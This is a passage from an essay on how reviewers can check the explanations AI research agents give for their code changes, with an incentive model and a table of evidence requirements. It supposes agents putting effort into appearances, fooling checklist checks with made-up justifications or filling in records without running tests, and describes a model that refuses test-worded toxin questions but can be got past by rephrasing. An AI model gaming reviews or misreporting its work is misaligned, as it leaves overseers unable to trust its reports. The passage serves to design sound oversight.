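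The agent should be able to object to the reviewer's test, but only before the runs, because almost any test will seem unfair after an unfavourable result. For example, it might point out that large shifts would push some parts out of the image.

The tester could be another AI system. *AIGS* (2024) describes an early research system that assigns falsification to a separate agent. But two agents based on the same model may overlook the same alternative explanations, so a different model or a person would be safer for testing important claims.

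Reviewers are already short of time. The organisers of ICML, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *What’s New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, report rising concern about the number of submissions that do little to advance the field, a problem they say generative AI has made worse. Fortunately, reviewers don't have to test every explanation. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, model an author who devotes a share e of their effort to sound work and the rest to appearances. If reviewers check a paper with probability q, the author maximizes

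f(e) + (1 − q)γ(1 − e)

where f(e) is the reward for sound work and γ is the reward for appearances when nobody checks. Suppose that f(e) = e − e²/2 and γ = 1.2. If reviewers check 80 percent of papers, the author's best choice is to put 76 percent of their effort into sound work. The figure falls to 40 percent if they check half the papers, and to zero if they check a tenth.

The numbers are illustrative, but they show why occasional checks can help and very rare ones may not. A laboratory that trains AI agents on how often reviewers accept their changes gives them much the same incentive that career advancement gives a human researcher. The agents must not be able to tell which explanations reviewers will test.

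A record without such checks could make matters worse. You et al. cite a 2024 experiment at NeurIPS in which authors used an AI assistant to check their answers to the conference's checklist. The assistant improved compliance, but authors could fool it with made-up justifications. An agent could likewise fill in all seven entries convincingly without running the test.

### Matching the requirements to the stakes

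Many useful changes don't need an explanation. If a laboratory adopts cropping only for its effect on accuracy, the reviewer can simply ask the agent to delete its explanation or label it as a guess. Otherwise, the next agent to read the code may treat the explanation as established and build on it. How much evidence to require depends on what people will do with the explanation:

| Use of the explanation | What the reviewer should require |
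|---|---|
| None, because the score is reason enough to adopt the change | New runs with and without the change |
| Choosing the next few experiments | The record, a measurement of M, and one breaking intervention with its control |
| A central claim in a paper, or the reason for an expensive training run | Also the predicted failure case, complete logs, a partial rerun and a test that the reviewer chooses |
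| A decision about safety | All of these, carried out by a separate team on the model that the laboratory plans to release |

Safety decisions need the strictest tests because a safe model and a dangerous one can get the same good score. Suppose a new training method makes a model refuse every test question about producing a toxin, and the agent that proposed the method says it removes the relevant knowledge from the model. If the model has only learned to refuse questions worded like those in the test, a user may get the answers by rephrasing the questions. The refusal rate on the test is the same in both cases, so the laboratory has to test the agent's explanation before relying on the method.
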